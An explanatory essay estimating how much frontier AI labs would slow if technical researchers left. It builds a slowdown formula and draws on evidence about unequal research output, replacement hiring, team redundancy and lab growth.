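# How much a frontier AI lab slows when researchers leave: replacement hiring, team redundancy and the weight of compute

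## What is being asked, and how the estimate is built

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that perform at or near the current best, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its researchers devise new methods, test them, and build the ones that work into the next model. When some of them leave, the lab loses part of that work, though new hires and colleagues make up some of the loss and the lab keeps its chips and data. A departure's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. This has to be estimated, because nobody can observe the same lab both with and without the departure.

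In 2026 Terence Coelho, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, asked for the rough order of magnitude of n, the number of technical AI researchers who would all have to quit to slow frontier progress twofold over the next year. One reply estimated the effect of losing a random researcher, which he found surprising but had not meant to ask about. In an edit he explained that he meant the n people whose absence would slow progress most, chosen with knowledge of the history of every researcher at the top labs, and that the labs could hire replacements immediately. He suggested assuming that there are about 10,000 researchers and that a fifth of them do four fifths of the work, and said he was most curious about how unequal their contributions are.

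The edit matters a good deal. If somebody with perfect knowledge picks who leaves, the effect per person is as large as possible, so n is as small as possible. Real leavers choose to go for money or conscience, or leave because a visa runs out, and the same number of them will normally slow a lab less. The allowance for hiring pushes n up, because a lab that loses fifty people and recruits fifty loses only the difference between what the two groups get done, plus the work left undone while the positions were vacant.

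### The debate the question belongs to

The debate over whether to try to slow AI predates Coelho's question. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea without thinking it through. She counted three things as slowing: slower AI progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Departures mostly affect the first, and also the second when a researcher moves from building capabilities to studying safety. Most of the means she lists are undramatic, such as declining to spend a career advancing AI, persuading others to stop, or coordinating researchers who think their work might kill everyone.

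Grace had heard the objection that delay is futile because it only postpones the outcome by a few years. She suspected that this came from a bad habit of treating any temporary delay as no delay at all, and answered that "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities". Even a year or two gives time for safety research, and for politics and public opinion to change. That is a reason to estimate how long a delay would last, though her essay makes few such estimates. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

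The arms-race objection, that the careless will get there first if the careful slow down, is harder to answer. Grace replied with a toy game between two builders. When building carries little risk of destroying everyone, each side always does best to build. When destruction is near certain, neither does, and at a 50 per cent risk each does best to copy the other. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a similar example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In it, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Rushing then makes sense against a rival who rushes, but may make no sense against one who holds back. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, has since questioned whether coordination is as hard as people suppose.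 These arguments imply that how much a departure slows anything depends on what other labs do, but they don't settle the amount.

By the summer of 2026 the debate had moved inside the labs. More than 1,200 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*). A resignation can affect politics as well as research output, but the estimate covers only research output.

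### What counts as removal

Removal means only a lawful departure or absence. The simplest case is a resignation. Poaching, where a rival hires the researcher away, is just as great a loss to the first lab, but the researcher's work continues at the rival. A non-compete clause, which bars a leaver from joining a competitor for some months, keeps the researcher out of both labs while it is in force. Visa rules can also end a researcher's work. According to *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, holders of an H-1B, an American work visa, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job.

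That post proposes a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least a fixed number of months, but the promise would bind only once enough of their peers across the frontier labs had made it too. They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work. A researcher who stops capabilities work therefore counts as removed even if they stay on the payroll.

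*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that American labour law counts joint action by two or more workers over their working conditions as "concerted activity", and that a company may not fire them for striking over those conditions. They may also strike over a safety issue unrelated to their workplace, but the law then doesn't protect them from being fired.

### How a lab makes a better model

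A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training passes text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Before a lab commits its chips to a full-sized run, its researchers have to choose the model's structure, the mix of data, how fast the numbers should change, and what further training should follow, such as training on problems whose answers a computer can check. They cannot work most of this out on paper, so they try ideas on smaller models, discard most of the ideas, combine the rest and see whether the gains hold up as the models get bigger.

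A new model can beat the last one because the lab used more computing power, more or better data, or better methods. Improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, and it is measured by how much less compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the compute, the lab can save the rest or use it to train a stronger model.

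Research labour, the work of designing, running and interpreting experiments, feeds mainly into algorithmic progress. It requires experimental compute, the computing power used to try ideas rather than to train or serve the released model. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on going faster was how long experiments take to run, and one described a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. If experiments are already queuing, losing a few of the people who submit them might seem to slow the lab very little.

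*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue that labour matters as well as compute. It imagines two companies with the same total compute, about 10 million H100-years (an H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia). NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none of them better than the median at a frontier lab, and one week, with 50 times as many chips to keep the total equal. If compute alone set the pace, both would make the same algorithmic progress, so anyone who expects SlowCorp to make much less accepts that labour matters. The thought experiment doesn't show how much labour matters to a lab that loses five per cent of its staff, because SlowCorp loses headcount, skill and calendar time together, and far more of each than the lab would.

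### Pace, frontier and date

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing one lab, slowing the frontier, or delaying a milestone, and an answer for one of these can be badly wrong for another.

A lab's pace is how fast its own best model improves. The frontier's pace is how fast the best available model improves, whoever makes it. Carlsmith's discussion of restraint by a single company shows how much the two can differ. A lab with a lead can slow down and stay in front only until the lead runs out, and if it drops out, the others continue. *Slowing AI*, a short post, treats slowing the leading labs as roughly necessary and sufficient for slowing AI. It adds that a lab that uses up its lead now won't have it later, and that some measures would slow the leaders while followers catch up. A wave of resignations at one company could easily have that effect.

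The date of a milestone depends on both the depth and the duration of the slowdown. Suppose the frontier moves at half speed for one year, as in Coelho's question, and then returns to its old pace. Six months of progress are lost, so every milestone that was more than a year away arrives six months late. If the pace stays halved for good, a milestone that was three years away takes six. A slowdown by a fraction D (0.5 for a halving) that lasts T years loses D × T years of progress at the old pace, while a permanent one delays a milestone Y years away by Y × D/(1 − D) years. The delay from a temporary slowdown shrinks if progress later speeds up for unrelated reasons, such as a large new supply of chips, because the lab then makes up the lost progress faster.

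Most departures look more like the temporary case, since labs hire replacements and the remaining colleagues learn the work. A pledge to stop work for a set number of months is also temporary, by design. A lab would slow permanently only if it lost something that hiring can't restore, such as skills that new people cannot learn. Policy proposals also differ on this. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that every firm release new frontier models less often, which would keep adding to the delay for as long as the firms comply.

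Some advocates want a larger slowdown than Coelho's halving. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who with Kokotajlo argues for delaying superintelligence, speaks of spreading its development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. That would cut the pace by about nine tenths for years.

### The formula

The estimate for one lab is:

Lab slowdown = q × (1 − (1 − s(1−h)(1−c))^a)

Multiplying the result by f gives the slowdown of the frontier. Each symbol normally lies between 0 and 1.

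| Symbol | Meaning | At 0 | At 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | Gross loss: the share of the lab's research output that the leavers had been producing | They produced nothing | They produced all of it |
| h | Replacement: the part of the loss that new hires restore within the period | No useful hires yet | Hires restore everything |
| c | Team redundancy: the part of what is still missing that colleagues restore | Nobody can cover | Colleagues cover everything |
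| a | Elasticity: the percentage fall in the pace of algorithmic progress when research labour falls by one per cent and compute stays fixed | People make no difference | Pace falls in step with labour |
| q | The share of the lab's capability progress that is algorithmic | All gains come from compute and data | All gains come from better methods |
| f | Pass-through: the share of the lab's slowdown that shows up in the best available AI | Rivals fill the gap | The frontier slows as much as the lab |

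The innermost term, s(1−h)(1−c), is the net loss. If the leavers did a tenth of a lab's research, hiring restores half of that over the year, and colleagues restore half of the remainder, the net loss is 2.5 per cent. c has to be a share of what hiring leaves undone, not of the original loss, or some of the recovered work is counted twice. h has to be measured over a stated period, because a perfect replacement who starts after six months restores only half of a year's output.

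After a net loss of 2.5 per cent, the lab has 97.5 per cent of its research labour. Raising 0.975 to the power a gives the share of its speed of algorithmic progress that remains. The exponent is usually below one because the chips stay when people leave. Each remaining researcher then has more compute, and the lab can drop its least promising experiments first. Subtracting the result from one gives the loss of algorithmic speed. The factor q then scales this loss down, because bigger training runs and new data keep improving the models.

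For small losses the whole expression is close to a plain product:

Lab slowdown ≈ q × a × s(1−h)(1−c)

The product is accurate enough for a handful of resignations but underestimates the slowdown from a mass walkout. With a at 0.5 and a net loss of 10 per cent, the product gives a 5 per cent fall in algorithmic speed and the full formula gives 5.1 per cent. At a net loss of 50 per cent, they give 25 and 29 per cent.

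Even the full formula becomes less reliable when losses are large, because it treats *a* as constant. How *a* behaves depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily compute can replace researchers. If the two are strong complements, each of little use without the other, the remaining researchers become more of a bottleneck as others leave, and *a* rises towards one. If compute substitutes well for people, *a* falls. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find strong substitution in one version of their model and strong complementarity in another, so the direction of the formula's error is uncertain. The value of *a* may also change over time, so one that fitted a lab in 2023 may not fit it now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks done by either people or AI systems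 running on the lab's chips, and the share that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves.

The formula also fails in the extreme case where everyone leaves and nobody replaces them. It gives a slowdown of q, as if training runs would continue without researchers, but the lab would stop.

When a researcher leaves to join a rival, the rival speeds up, so f is lower than it would be if the same person had gone on leave. It can fall below zero if the rival is already ahead.

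Coelho's question covers all the top labs together, and the simplest approach is to treat them as one big lab. Then s is a share of the whole group's research, hires that one member takes from another no longer count towards h, and f is close to one unless some lab outside the group is near the front. Halving the pace would take a net loss of 1 − (1 − 0.5/q)^(1/a). We can work back from that loss through c and h to s, and then convert s to a number of people, a step that depends on the inequality Coelho was curious about. If q is below one half, the equation has no solution, and within this model no number of departures would halve the pace.

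## How much of a lab's research rests on a few people

No lab publishes s, the leavers' share of its research, and a lab might struggle to calculate it because a new model combines the work of hundreds of people. Estimating s therefore requires assumptions about how unequal researchers' contributions are and how highly the leavers rank among those contributors.

### Ten leavers from a staff of 1,000

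If 1,000 researchers all contribute equally and ten leave, s is 1 per cent, whoever they are.

Suppose instead that output is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens when output is the product of many factors and not their sum. A researcher who is 30 per cent better than a colleague at each of eight steps, from choosing the problem to interpreting the result, gets about eight times as much done (1.3^8 ≈ 8.2). The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, sets the degree of inequality. When σ is 1, the researcher at the 99th percentile does ten times as much as the median one. The share of the total that comes from the top fraction p of the staff is:

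Share = Φ(σ − z)

Here z is how many standard deviations above the mean the top group starts (2.33 for the top 1 per cent), and Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve below x. The top ten therefore account for Φ(−1.33), or about 9 per cent.

A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail than a lognormal. The proportion of people whose output exceeds x falls as x^(−α), so each doubling of x removes the same proportion of those still above it, whereas in a lognormal each doubling removes a larger proportion than the last. If a fifth of the researchers do four fifths of the work, as Coelho suggests, α is about 1.16 and the top fraction p of researchers does p^0.139 of the work. For the top ten of 1,000 researchers, that is 0.01^0.139, or 53 per cent. This is consistent with applying the 80/20 rule repeatedly within the top fifth, which gives 64 per cent of the work to the top 4 per cent of researchers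 and 51 per cent to the top 0.8 per cent.

The 53 per cent figure depends more on the Pareto shape than on the 80/20 rule. Under a lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.68, the top fifth also do four fifths of the work, but the top ten people do only 26 per cent. The 53 per cent figure also assumes that the staff fit the Pareto curve exactly. If a lab drew 1,000 people at random from that distribution, its top ten would usually do closer to a third of the work, because much of the curve's total comes from people so rare that a group of 1,000 seldom includes one.

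| Distribution of output | Share of the top 200 | Share of the top ten | Expected share of a random ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 56% | 9% | 1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.68 | 80% | 26% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 1% |

Ten people picked at random do 1 per cent of the work on average, however unequally the work is divided. In the Pareto case that average is misleading, because the occasional group that includes one of the top ten contributors pulls it up. About nine times in ten, a random group includes none of them and does just under half a per cent of the work.

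Real departures fall somewhere between the random ten and the top ten. A rival tries to poach the best people, but it has imperfect information about who they are. The lognormal formula can be extended to include this. If ρ is the correlation between the rival's ranking score and the logarithm of true output, the people at the top of its list do Φ(ρσ − z) of the work. With ρ at 0.5 and σ at 1, the rival's ten do 3.4 per cent of the work, compared with 9 per cent if it ranked them perfectly. People who leave over conscience or a visa are probably closer to a random sample, though nobody has measured this.

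### Counting papers and patents

Direct evidence on unequal research output goes back a century and consists mostly of publication counts. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some laboratory staff published at least fifty times as fast as others. He argued that the logarithm of the publication rate follows a bell curve, and explained this by many small advantages that compound. A fifty-fold gap fits this lognormal distribution very well and does not require the more top-heavy Pareto. If σ is 1, the person at the 97.5th percentile produces fifty times as much as the person at the 2.5th, but the top 1 per cent still produce only 9 per cent of the output.

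Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, looked at the same kind of data and pointed out that more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote most of the papers. Some of the staff who published nothing were presumably doing work that doesn't appear in papers.

Alfred Lotka found a steeper pattern among chemists and physicists in 1926. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, restates it: the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one, and about 60 per cent of authors publish only once. Under Lotka's law, the share of papers written by the top 1 per cent depends on the maximum assumed for any one author. It is about 19 per cent if the maximum is 100 papers and 38 per cent if it is 1,000. The law also describes everyone who ever published in a field, including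 people who wrote one paper and left, and a lab employs few such people.

Research output looks more equal over long careers. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review by Daniel and Todd, reports that the top 1 per cent of scientists write 4.0 per cent of papers and receive 7.2 per cent of citations. These figures come from a lognormal model (σ of about 0.58 for papers and 0.87 for citations) fitted to physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. In jobs such as cooking, the top 1 per cent produce 3.7 per cent of the output. Among relatively well-cited authors in the journal *Nature*, the top 1 per cent hold an estimated 26 per cent of the citations. Daniel and Todd suggest that inequality tends to be greater in more heavily selected groups. A frontier lab is such a group, so I would not treat 7.2 per cent as an upper limit.

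The evidence for the extreme Pareto figure is weaker. In *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argue that the evidence doesn't support a well-known 2012 paper's conclusion that performance follows a power law, the family of distributions that includes the Pareto. Daniel and Todd likewise warn that data seldom distinguish a power law from a lognormal, and that extrapolating from either is risky.

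Evidence from inside companies is closer to the case of an AI lab, but there is less of it. In *Inventors are not alike*, Ernst, Leptien and Vitt (2000) studied the patents of industrial research staff in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering at 43 German companies. They found that a very small group of inventors produced most of the patented output, allowing for quality as well as number. Daniel and Todd list programmers' output as heavy-tailed but give no share for the top 1 per cent. They note that claims of a tenfold gap between the best programmers and the average are very common, and that the claim is made without a source in one influential company presentation.

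All these counts miss much of what a lab's researchers do. A paper credits all its authors but not the colleagues who kept the chips running, cleaned the data or showed that a promising idea fails at scale. AI companies also publish little of their best work. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers who left universities for industry wrote about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities.

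Success can also lead to more success, as when one grant helps a researcher win the next. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis use data that include research grants to American computer scientists. They point out that a heavy tail alone doesn't show whether a few people have come to dominate or whether skill has had a fair chance to build up.

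Luck also makes s harder to estimate, because s is the share of next year's work that the leavers would have done, and every count measures past work. In the physicists' model, luck accounts for most of the variation in citations to a single paper but averages out over a career. A year at a lab contains only a few big projects, so it is more like a single paper than a career. The ten people with the best results last year were partly lucky, and would probably have done a smaller share of the work next year.

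### What pay shows

Pay seems to avoid these problems, since an employer sees the unpublished work and has a reason to value it correctly. Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities, in 2015 dollars. The figures exclude unexercised stock options and end before the bidding wars of the mid-2020s, so top pay is probably much higher now.

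The $1.94 million is about 12 times the average pay of men doing AI research in industry from 2011 to 2021 ($158,000), and about 17 times the average for women ($113,000). If output were lognormally distributed and exactly as unequal as pay, the top 1 per cent of researchers would do roughly a tenth of the work.

In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho gives a reason to think that researchers' output is less unequal than their pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in earnings. Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1 per cent, but is far more famous than the runner-up. The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a very large market and employers can't easily replace quality with quantity.

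Ho argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a handful of models serve them all, so one improvement reaches everyone. If one researcher's better judgement makes the model of a lab with $20 billion in revenue 0.1 per cent more valuable to customers, that judgement is worth $20 million a year, even if the next-best candidate would have done nearly as well. So a researcher paid ten times the median need not produce ten times as much. Ho thinks pay rises further because people believe the race will have one big winner, which makes even a slightly better chance of winning worth a lot.

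The growth of the pay gap between top earners in industry and at universities fits this account. The gap grew fivefold in twenty years, and it is hard to believe that the best people in industry became five times better relative to the best professors. But Akcigit and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger datasets and faster chips made frontier research much more productive. A researcher with a thousand times as many chips may get more done, and higher pay would then reflect higher output. But part of that output is due to the chips, which stay at the lab when the researcher leaves.

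Ho mentions two other things that top salaries buy, which distort an estimate of s in opposite directions. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A rival will pay a lot for this knowledge, but the old lab still has the results, so the price overstates its loss. Many leading researchers also manage teams. A manager's departure can set the lab back by more than the loss of their own research, because the team may lose direction or stall until somebody else takes over.

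I think the pay figures are closer to an upper limit on how unequal output is than to a measure of it. Together with the citation data, they suggest that the ten most productive people in a staff of 1,000 produce 5 to 10 per cent of the output, with a high estimate of about 25 per cent if the staff is very select. The 53 per cent figure is possible, but none of the evidence so far supports it.

### Taste, compute and overlapping ideas

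We can't tell from a researcher's share of output whether several ordinary researchers could do the work of one excellent one. The argument that they couldn't is based on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

Ho gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Adding more very good researchers hardly helps, because they arrive at the same two insights. They would need 15 experiments to match the superstar, and the lab only has enough chips for ten. The superstar is only 50% more productive than each of the others, but the lab loses a third of its insights if the superstar leaves and none if one of the others does.

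The example depends heavily on the assumption that the very good researchers all miss the same things. If each instead had an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from any given experiment, two of them would average 3.6 insights between them, more than the superstar. People who trained in the same few places and read the same papers probably share some blind spots, but surely not all of them.

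In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft about AI's effect on innovation, Cunningham (2025) observes that judgement helps a great deal if good ideas share some structure, but if ideas pay off at random, better thinking doesn't help and the limit is how many ideas one can test. The same should hold for human researchers' taste. Researchers acquire taste partly by running experiments, as *You can't skip exploration* argues, so colleagues who worked through the same results with a star researcher will have picked up some of it.

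A model of diminishing returns pulls the other way. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking a tree. Humans can reach every apple, while AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lowest fraction λ. If x_H and x_A are the spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find unpicked apples, then:

Apples remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

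The first term represents the easy results and the second the hard ones. Agents soon use up the easy results, and after that a second agent adds almost nothing.

Cunningham and Shetty wrote this about humans and machines, and Ho applies it to researchers of equal quality in a note to his essay. If researchers search independently and find ideas at a rate proportional to how many are left, each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If a lab's staff finds 80 per cent of the ideas within its reach in a year, losing 1 per cent of the staff reduces the number of ideas found by only about 0.4 per cent, because the remaining researchers find many of the ideas that those who left would have found. By the same logic, a superstar matters less in a lab that already has many of them.

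I am less sure that this carries over to progress as labs measure it. In the model, each unit of human effort removes a constant proportion of the remaining apples, and algorithmic progress is also measured proportionally. If the compute needed shrinks in step with the unpicked apples, 1 per cent less human effort reduces the year's progress (measured in logarithms) by a full 1 per cent, and the diminishing returns disappear. Cunningham and Shetty's model also assumes that researchers search without direction, though real colleagues reduce overlap by talking to each other and dividing up the work. And it leaves out the shortage of compute that gives taste its value in Ho's example.

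The two arguments are more compatible than they first appear. Losing a researcher slows a lab little if colleagues can reach the same ideas, but a lot if nobody else there would find them, even when the researcher's total output is modest. The formula accounts for overlap through c, team redundancy, so s should be the leavers' unadjusted share of the work. Lowering s for overlap and then applying c counts the overlap twice.

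### The claim about 100 people

People sometimes say that only about 100 people can build a leading model. If so, the top-ranked researchers would matter far more than any of the figures above suggest. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, quotes an accomplished but unnamed AI technologist who had once told the author that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author gives no basis for the number and says it has since grown, but maintains that very few people can extend the frontier.

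The essay lists eight organisations that build such models. If the 100 people were spread evenly among them, each would have about a dozen. If only those dozen people had the knowledge and they all left together, the lab might be unable to make its next model, however small their share of the daily work. The claim is therefore more about redundancy than output, and it is most plausible for a new technique that few people have tried. More of the staff learn the method with each large training run.

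A researcher who knows the whole recipe also can't necessarily carry it out alone. The Brookings essay describes teams that manage tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and says that anything new "requires many hands". Its author is arguing that AI workers have more power than they realise, which is a reason for some caution about the striking number he passes on second-hand. But he concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a model's release, and that when people resign, others take their place.

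## How quickly and how fully a lab hires replacements

When a researcher leaves, the lab loses output until it fills the post and while the new hire learns the job. The loss continues after that if the new hire is not as good as the person who left. Replacement, h in the formula, combines these three effects.

Suppose a researcher leaves on 1 January. The lab takes three months to fill the post, and the new hire then improves steadily from nothing to full speed over six months. At full speed, the hire does 80 per cent of what the leaver did. The lab therefore gets no work from the post from January to March, the equivalent of 2.4 months of the leaver's work from April to September, and another 2.4 from October to December. That is 4.8 months out of 12, so h is 0.4. Of the 7.2 months still missing, the vacancy accounts for 3, the learning for 3 and the lower quality for 1.2.

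If the post stays empty for v months, learning takes r months and the hire ends up doing a fraction k of the leaver's work, then over a period of T months:

h = k × (T − v − r/2) / T

This holds as long as the hire reaches full speed before the period ends. Over two years, the same example gives an h of 0.6, because only the quality gap remains in the second year. The inputs are illustrative, since labs seldom publish how long they take to fill a research post or how long a new hire takes to become useful.

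The share of lost output that replacements restore in the first year, h, depends heavily on who leaves. In the lab of 1,000 people with lognormal output and σ at 1, the top ten do 9 per cent of the work. Suppose the lab replaces any ten leavers with ten people of average ability, on the same timetable. The hires then restore 0.5 per cent of the lab's output in the first year, whoever left. For ten random leavers that is half the loss, so h is 0.5. For the ten people a rival picked with imperfect information, who did 3.4 per cent of the work, h is about 0.15, and for the top ten it is about 0.06. A high s therefore usually comes with a low h, and an estimate that combines star leavers with an ordinary rate of replacement will understate the slowdown.

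Schneier and Nathan Sanders would put k closer to one. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, they argue that good institutions keep up their output beyond any one person's career, and that betting on stars is a poor use of money. Their evidence is that papers by larger teams have more impact and that the most cited scientists do their best-known work in teams. This shows that research needs many people, but a team can still depend on one of its members.

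### Evidence from unexpected deaths

The best measurements of replacement come from small German firms. People usually leave a job for reasons connected with how the firm is doing, which makes it hard to tell what their leaving caused. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) avoided this problem by studying about 34,000 unexpected deaths of employees between 1980 and 2008 at firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. They included only people under 65 with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each person who died with a worker of the same age, sex and education and similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody had died, and compared how the two groups of firms changed.

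By the first 1 July after the death, on average about six months later, the firms had hired 0.40 more workers than the comparison firms but still employed 0.34 fewer people. A year after that, they employed 0.12 fewer, and later the gap was too small to detect. Some of the workers who died would have left anyway, so by the first July the death alone had reduced the firm's headcount by 0.87 of a worker, and the firm had made up about 60 per cent of that reduction. If every vacancy had the same chance of closing each month, this would imply an average wait of about five months. The shortfall in the second year suggests that some vacancies lasted much longer.

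Colleagues' pay also rose by about 0.6 per cent in the year after the death, and those colleagues became slightly more likely to stay. The gains went mainly to people in the same line of work. A firm that could instantly hire an equally good outsider would have no reason to pay its existing staff more. Using a model of how firms set wages, Jäger and colleagues infer that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of that worker's annual salary. Surveys of recruitment and training costs typically estimate these at about one month's pay, but they exclude the cost of keeping colleagues and of losing someone unusually well suited to the job.

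They also estimate that the faster a firm hires, the more each additional hire costs. If the same is true of AI labs, replacing a hundred people at once costs more than a hundred times as much as replacing one, and a lab that is already doubling in size pays more for each replacement than it would if it were growing slowly.

The results for specialised workers are suggestive but much less precise. In the abstract of an earlier version, Jäger and Heining report that colleagues in other occupations lose pay when a high-skilled or specialised worker dies. A natural explanation is that the specialist had made those colleagues more productive, in which case the firm loses more than the specialist's own work. The 2024 version again finds falls in other occupations, but the overall effect of a highly educated worker's death on colleagues' pay is a fall of €84 (standard error €182), which is indistinguishable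 from zero. Pay for colleagues in the same job rose by €187 where few local people did that job and by €122 where many did, but that difference isn't statistically significant either.

The typical worker in the study had an apprenticeship and earned about €32,000 a year in a firm of 14 people, so the numbers can't be assumed to apply to an AI lab. A lab can offer far more money, but it needs much rarer skills. Still, the study suggests that three months is an optimistic estimate for filling a vacancy if a firm isn't already recruiting.

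### Departures against growth

Frontier labs are always recruiting. A lab of 1,000 that doubles in a year adds about two people a day at the start and nearly four a day by the end, so ten departures disappear from its headcount within a week. Recent growth has been of this order or faster:

| Lab | Period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | During 2023 | 85 | 300 | 3.5-fold |
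| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 5.6-fold |
| OpenAI | During 2023, from February | 375 | 770 | 2.1-fold |
| OpenAI | Plan for 2026 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 1.8-fold |

The 2023 figures come from The Information. Anthropic's later figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. They imply that its headcount doubled about every eight months, with a net gain of seven people a day on average. OpenAI's plan is less certain because the Financial Times attributed it to two unnamed people and Reuters could not confirm it, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. All of these totals include sales, finance and other staff. Technical employees make up 56 per cent of Anthropic's staff, according to Financial Express's *From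 AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which describes a report by the company's own research institute.

Growth on this scale makes departures look less harmful than they are, because people who would have joined anyway aren't replacements. If the lab of 1,000 already hires everyone suitable it can find, ten departures leave it with 1,990 people at the end of the year instead of 2,000, and h is zero despite a thousand new arrivals. If it is hiring towards a fixed target, it recruits ten extra people and h is positive. OpenAI's reported plan looks like a target, but a lab can set a target and still be short of good candidates. Even when h is zero, the lab reaches each size only a few days later, so the loss is small if the leavers were ordinary staff.

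Experience takes much longer to replace than headcount. Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023, so at most 6 per cent of its staff in September 2026 can have been there since then. At a steady rate of growth, more than 60 per cent would have joined within the past year. If an early employee leaves, the company can restore its headcount within a day, but nobody it hires will have three years' knowledge of what it has tried and why those attempts failed. The people who could teach the newcomer are also busy teaching other recent hires.

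Financial Express reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent because its teams increasingly use Claude, the company's AI model, to write code and find bugs. Experienced recruits should need less time to learn, which raises h, but fewer of them are looking for work. Hires per recruiter at Anthropic were 1.4 times as high in May 2026 as in December 2025. Around a third of the machine-learning managers Anthropic surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. If a manager leaves a post empty because AI agents do the work, h is zero for that post, even though the lab may have lost little. The recovered work is counted under c, team redundancy.

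### Where the replacements come from

Labs hire "from the same small pool of researchers", according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. A rival's researcher is the ideal replacement because they already know how to train a large model, but hiring them leaves the rival with a vacancy, so the labs as a group are still one researcher short.

Hiring from another frontier lab can also make the first year worse for the labs as a group. Suppose lab A loses a researcher and takes three months to hire an equally good one from a university, who needs six months to reach full speed and averages half speed until then. The group loses six researcher-months that year. If A instead spends the three months hiring from lab B, and the new person needs only two months to settle in, A loses four researcher-months. But B now has a vacancy, and if it hires from a university on the same terms,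 it loses another six before the year ends, which brings the group's loss to ten. The share of the year's lost work that hiring recovers, h, rises from 0.5 to 0.67 for A but falls from 0.5 to 0.17 for the group. Each further hire from within the group adds another vacancy and another period of learning, until a lab hires from outside or decides not to fill the post.

Labs can also hire from universities, but they have already drawn on them heavily. By 2019, 68 per cent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of a study by Akcigit and colleagues. Those who moved permanently from academia to industry earned 63 per cent more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Young, well-known researchers are the most likely to move. Schneier cites a model based on nearly seven million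 papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to leave for industry the next year as researchers ten years in with average citations. Secrecy makes recruiting them more expensive, because industry jobs that allow publication attract researchers at salaries about 20 per cent lower than jobs that forbid it.

Labs can also hire from start-ups. In a "reverse-acquihire", a large company hires a start-up's best people without buying the start-up. Meta reportedly offered one start-up co-founder $250 million over four years, according to Schneier. A lab may also rehire people it once lost. Axios recounts that one co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab was reportedly returning to OpenAI within days of announcing that she was leaving. A returning employee should learn the job faster than someone new to the lab. Hiring from a start-up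 slows frontier progress only if the start-up was contributing to that progress.

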